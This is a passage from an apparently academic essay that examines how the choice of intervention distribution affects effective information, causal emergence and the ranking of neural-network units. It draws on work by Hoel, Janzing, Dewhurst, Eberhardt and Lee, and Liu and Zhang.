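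The symmetry is doubtful in a trained network because a neuron's activation bins have an order and zero has a special role for a ReLU unit. The principle is also meant for someone who doesn't know which state will occur, but a researcher who runs the network can record how often each state occurs and decides which states to impose.

The principle also requires a list of alternatives, and there may be more than one way to list them. Janzing describes a device with three entrances for a ball. The first entrance splits into two channels that lead to separate exits, while the other two entrances both lead to a third exit, so there are four possible routes. Treating the entrances as equally likely gives the first a probability of 1/3, while treating the routes as equally likely gives it 1/2. If a ball in the first entrance is equally likely to take either channel, the information from entrance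 to exit is 0.918 bits with equally likely entrances and 1 bit with equally likely routes.

Janzing argues for weighting the causes equally first, and only then the effects possible from each. Otherwise, a cause becomes more likely just because it has more possible effects. This is a reason to choose q without looking at the mechanism, and it counts against channel capacity as a neutral default. But it doesn't determine which list of causes to start from. For a tanh neuron, weighting all outputs equally is different from weighting all input sums equally, and the principle gives no reason to prefer either.

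The most ambitious defence comes from integrated information theory, Tononi's theory of consciousness. The theory describes a system from its "intrinsic perspective", meaning what the system's mechanisms specify for the system itself. How often an outside observer sees each state does not matter from this perspective, so all states count equally. Hoel acknowledges that this defence depends on accepting the theory's postulates, including its analysis of consciousness.

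Even someone who accepts them would have trouble applying the defence here. A researcher who ranks units is an outside observer who wants to know what each unit contributes to an output of interest. The theory also assigns zero integrated information to purely feedforward systems, so a feedforward network has no intrinsic perspective to appeal to.

### The dispute over causal emergence

The uniform distribution has attracted the most criticism for its role in causal emergence, the claim that a coarse description of a system can have stronger causal relationships than a detailed one. Dewhurst (2020), in *Causal Emergence and Real Patterns*, discusses an example, adapted from Hoel, of a system with eight states. Each of the first seven leads to one of those seven at random, and the eighth always leads to itself. Uniform interventions on the eight states give an EI of 0.54 bits (Dewhurst reports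 0.18, which is this figure divided by log₂ 8). Merging the first seven leaves two states, each of which always leads to itself, and uniform interventions on those two give 1 bit.

As in the earlier four-state example, the gain comes entirely from changing q. State 8 has probability 1/8 in the detailed version and 1/2 in the merged one.

| Distribution over interventions | Eight states | Two merged states |
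|---|---|---|
| State 8 has probability 1/8 | 0.54 | 0.54 |
| State 8 has probability 1/2 | 1 | 1 |

More generally, merging states cannot raise the mutual information if the merged states inherit their probabilities from the detailed ones. Comolatti and Hoel credit the computer scientist Scott Aaronson with raising this as a possible criticism. In their simulations, EI for the whole system showed no causal emergence under the observed distribution.

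Eberhardt and Lee (2022), in *Causal Emergence*, object that the uniform distribution comes from outside the system and enters Hoel's theory twice, first to weight the merged states equally and again to weight the detailed states within each merged state equally. The second use can hide important differences. Their example is total cholesterol, which consists of two kinds that may have opposite effects on heart disease. Raising total cholesterol therefore has no definite effect until someone specifies the mixture, and assuming equal parts is an arbitrary choice. In one of their three-state examples, maximising EI merges two states whose outcome probabilities differ by a total of 0.8, out of a possible 2.

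The same ambiguity affects binned activations. Suppose a bin covers values from 0 to 1, and the network's answer changes only above 0.75. If the experimenter draws values uniformly from the bin, the answer changes a quarter of the time. If the experimenter instead draws from the unit's real activations in that bin, and these are all close to 0.1, the answer never changes. Eberhardt and Lee suggest that a more realistic intervention on a merged state might use the detailed state closest to the system's actual state. For a bin, that would be the value nearest to the unit's current activation.

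Eberhardt and Lee's other main objection concerns systems that run for several steps. One can find the best coarse description and then run it for two steps, or find the best description of the two-step process directly. They argue that the order shouldn't matter, but in Hoel's theory it generally does. In one three-state example, one order merges two of the states while the other keeps all three separate. They attribute the difference to Hoel's use of a uniform distribution at points where the system itself would produce a different one.

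Layered networks have a similar mismatch. Suppose a unit has four equally likely states and switches on a binary unit in the next layer only when it is in its highest state. The binary unit is then on a quarter of the time, but measuring its own EI means switching it on half the time. The two units' scores therefore come from different experiments, which makes it hard to follow information along a path. Natural distributions don't have this problem, because running the data through the network produces the distributions in every layer together.

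Eberhardt and Lee also compare Hoel's theory to channel capacity, which describes how a sender ought to use a channel, not how anyone uses it. They conclude that the theory is about potential causal emergence, and that whether a system realises this potential is an empirical question. Hoel had anticipated a similar objection in *When the Map Is Better Than the Territory*, replying that the experimenter's interventions reveal a causal structure that already exists, and that nature may sometimes supply a similar distribution of inputs. The first reply is right about the effects of each intervention, which don't depend on q, but it doesn't help with rankings, because different distributions give different rankings of the same structure.

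One of the paper's peer reviewers, in a report the journal published, agreed that uniform interventions are arbitrary and that the ones used at the two scales are usually incompatible, but saw nothing wrong with choosing them. The reviewer thought the choice restricts the theory to questions about the nature of a mechanism, rather than the activity a system actually displays. This seems a fair description of what EI is for.

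Dewhurst's criticism doesn't depend on q. He argues that EI belongs to the interventionist approach to causation associated with the philosopher James Woodward, which is more concerned with how scientists explain and control things than with what causal powers exist. Any intervention on a coarse description is also an intervention on the detailed states underneath it. A higher score at the coarse scale therefore shows that the coarse description is more informative, but not that any new causal power has appeared. Dewhurst calls this epistemic emergence and still considers it valuable. He compares it to Daniel Dennett's "real patterns", regularities that a higher-level description captures more efficiently than a complete record of the details.

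His argument applies directly to feature directions. Setting a feature direction changes the activations of the neurons that make it up, so setting the direction and changing those activations are the same intervention described in two ways. If the direction scores higher than any of its neurons, it may be a better variable for explaining or controlling the network, but it isn't an additional cause, even if q is perfectly justified.

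### Hoel's response and the ranking of units

Hoel accepts that his original theory needed the uniform distribution to detect causal emergence, and that a theory of emergence shouldn't depend on it. He still recommends the uniform distribution in his 2025 theory. If a coarse description had to take its probabilities from the detailed one, he argues, then measuring how strongly a light switch affects a bulb would require weighting by the number of atoms in each. This is a good reason to choose the distribution separately at each scale, but it doesn't show that the distribution should be uniform. One could equally use the proportion of time that people leave the switch on.

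More importantly, Hoel responds that the new theory doesn't need the recommendation, because gains at coarser scales also appear under other distributions. In its information-theoretic form, the new score is determinism minus degeneracy, which equals the mutual information divided by log₂ n. In one of his examples, eight states form two groups of four, and each state leads to a random member of its own group. Under uniform weights, the mutual information is 1 bit both before and after merging each group into a single state. But the new score rises from 1/3 to 1, because the maximum mutual information falls from 3 bits to 1.

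Hoel uses the observed distribution at both scales in this example. If the system is equally likely to start in either group, the observed distribution is uniform, so the example is a weak test. Comolatti and Hoel provide broader evidence, covering a dozen measures and three kinds of distribution. But in their main model, 16 states form two groups that alternate, and all three distributions become identical once each group is treated as a single state. Their test therefore varies the distribution only at the detailed scale.

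For deterministic units, simple algebra gives a more general result. Suppose a unit has n states and m different effects, with m at least 2, and the experimenter merges all states that have the same effect. If the merged states inherit their probabilities, the mutual information I_q stays the same, and the gain in Hoel's normalised score is

I_q × (1/log₂ m − 1/log₂ n)

If any states merged, the gain is positive under every q that gives a nonzero I_q. Hoel is therefore right that a gain doesn't require a uniform distribution. But its size is proportional to I_q, so it depends on q in the same way as the original score.

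Rankings depend on size. Units A and B each have four states and two effects, so each gains half of its I_q.

| Probabilities of states 1, 2, 3 and 4 | Gain for unit A | Gain for unit B |
|---|---|---|
| 1/4, 1/4, 1/4, 1/4 | 0.41 | 0.50 |
| 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 | 0.49 | 0.44 |

Both units show a gain under both distributions, but their order reverses from one distribution to the other. The kind of robustness Hoel claims can therefore hold even when the ranking is unstable.

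Much of the published evidence also comes from noisy systems, where merging states can average out the noise. Comolatti and Hoel found the largest gains when determinism was low and degeneracy was high. *Consilience in Causation* (2025), the journal version of their paper, adds that causal emergence is often negative in systems with no uncertainty at the detailed scale. In a fixed context, a deterministic unit has no noise to average out, so any gain comes from merging states that have the same effect, and there is no gain if all its states have different effects.

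### Relativity to a purpose

None of these defences shows that one distribution is best for every question. Another response to the sceptic is to accept this and treat q as part of the question. Chvykov and Hoel count the available interventions as part of a causal model, and give the example of a bacterial population that grows exponentially. It makes sense to call the growth rate a cause of the population's size only if there is some way, at least hypothetically, to change the rate and observe the result. Without one, the rate is only a number that describes a curve.

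Restricting the available interventions can also increase EI, as in the earlier comparison with an on-off switch. For a linear dimmer switch with intervention and effect errors of 0.3, uniform interventions over the whole range transmit less than 0.28 bits, assuming that the errors can extend past the ends of the range. Interventions that use only the two end positions, equally often, transmit at least 0.47 bits. It is reasonable for EI to differ between a user who can reach only the end positions and one who can reach every setting, because they are asking different questions about the same switch.

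A researcher can impose almost any activation in a network, so capability alone rules out very few interventions. The restriction has to come from what the researcher wants to know.

Sometimes this settles the matter completely. Suppose the researcher plans one specific edit, such as setting a unit to zero, and wants to know which units would respond most to it. There are then only two interventions to consider, leaving the unit alone and making the edit. For each input, the score is the entropy of q if the edit changes the effect, and 0 if it doesn't. The average score is therefore

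H(q) × (share of inputs on which the edit changes the effect)

If every unit has the same q, H(q) is also the same and can't affect the ranking. For example, if the edit changes the network's answer on 30% of inputs for one unit and 10% for another, the units score 0.3 and 0.1 bits with equal weights, and 0.14 and 0.05 bits with a nine-to-one split. The choice of edit still matters, since zero and realistic replacement values gave opposite results for Yavuz's neurons. But a researcher who intends to use a particular edit has already made that choice.

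Other purposes also narrow the options. Explaining ordinary behaviour calls for the natural distribution, and checking the worst case calls for channel capacity. The sceptic's argument is strongest against a researcher who has no such purpose and only wants to know which units are "important". That question doesn't determine a distribution, so any ranking depends on a choice that the question doesn't justify.

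Liu and Zhang (2026), in *Generalized Emergence through Coarse-Graining*, defend a similar relativity for emergence. They count a coarse description as emergent only relative to a chosen property and way of merging the details, and anyone who claims emergence has to specify both. They deny that this is a deficiency, because they define emergence relative to the purpose of the research. They also warn that choosing the merging that maximises a property removes only some of the dependence on the observer, because the observer still has to choose the property and several mergings may be equally good.

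Scores that are relative to a purpose can be abused. Someone who wants unit A to outrank unit B could try several datasets and report one that gives this ranking. Choosing q before computing the scores would prevent this. Publishing the recorded effects along with q would also help, because other researchers could recompute the ranking under a different distribution.

When a purpose leaves several distributions open, a researcher can report only the orderings that hold under all of them. Liu and Zhang treat multiple properties similarly. When they reduce a polygon from 81 vertices to 9 in one example, one measure of symmetry improves and another gets worse, so they don't count the result as emergence. Unit B outranks unit A under both the uniform distribution and the natural distribution from the first dataset, so a researcher who considers only those two can report that B comes first. Adding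 the second dataset, where A leads, leaves the two units unranked. Adding distributions can remove an ordering but never reverse it, so a critic who doubts a reported ordering can test it by proposing another distribution that suits the same purpose.
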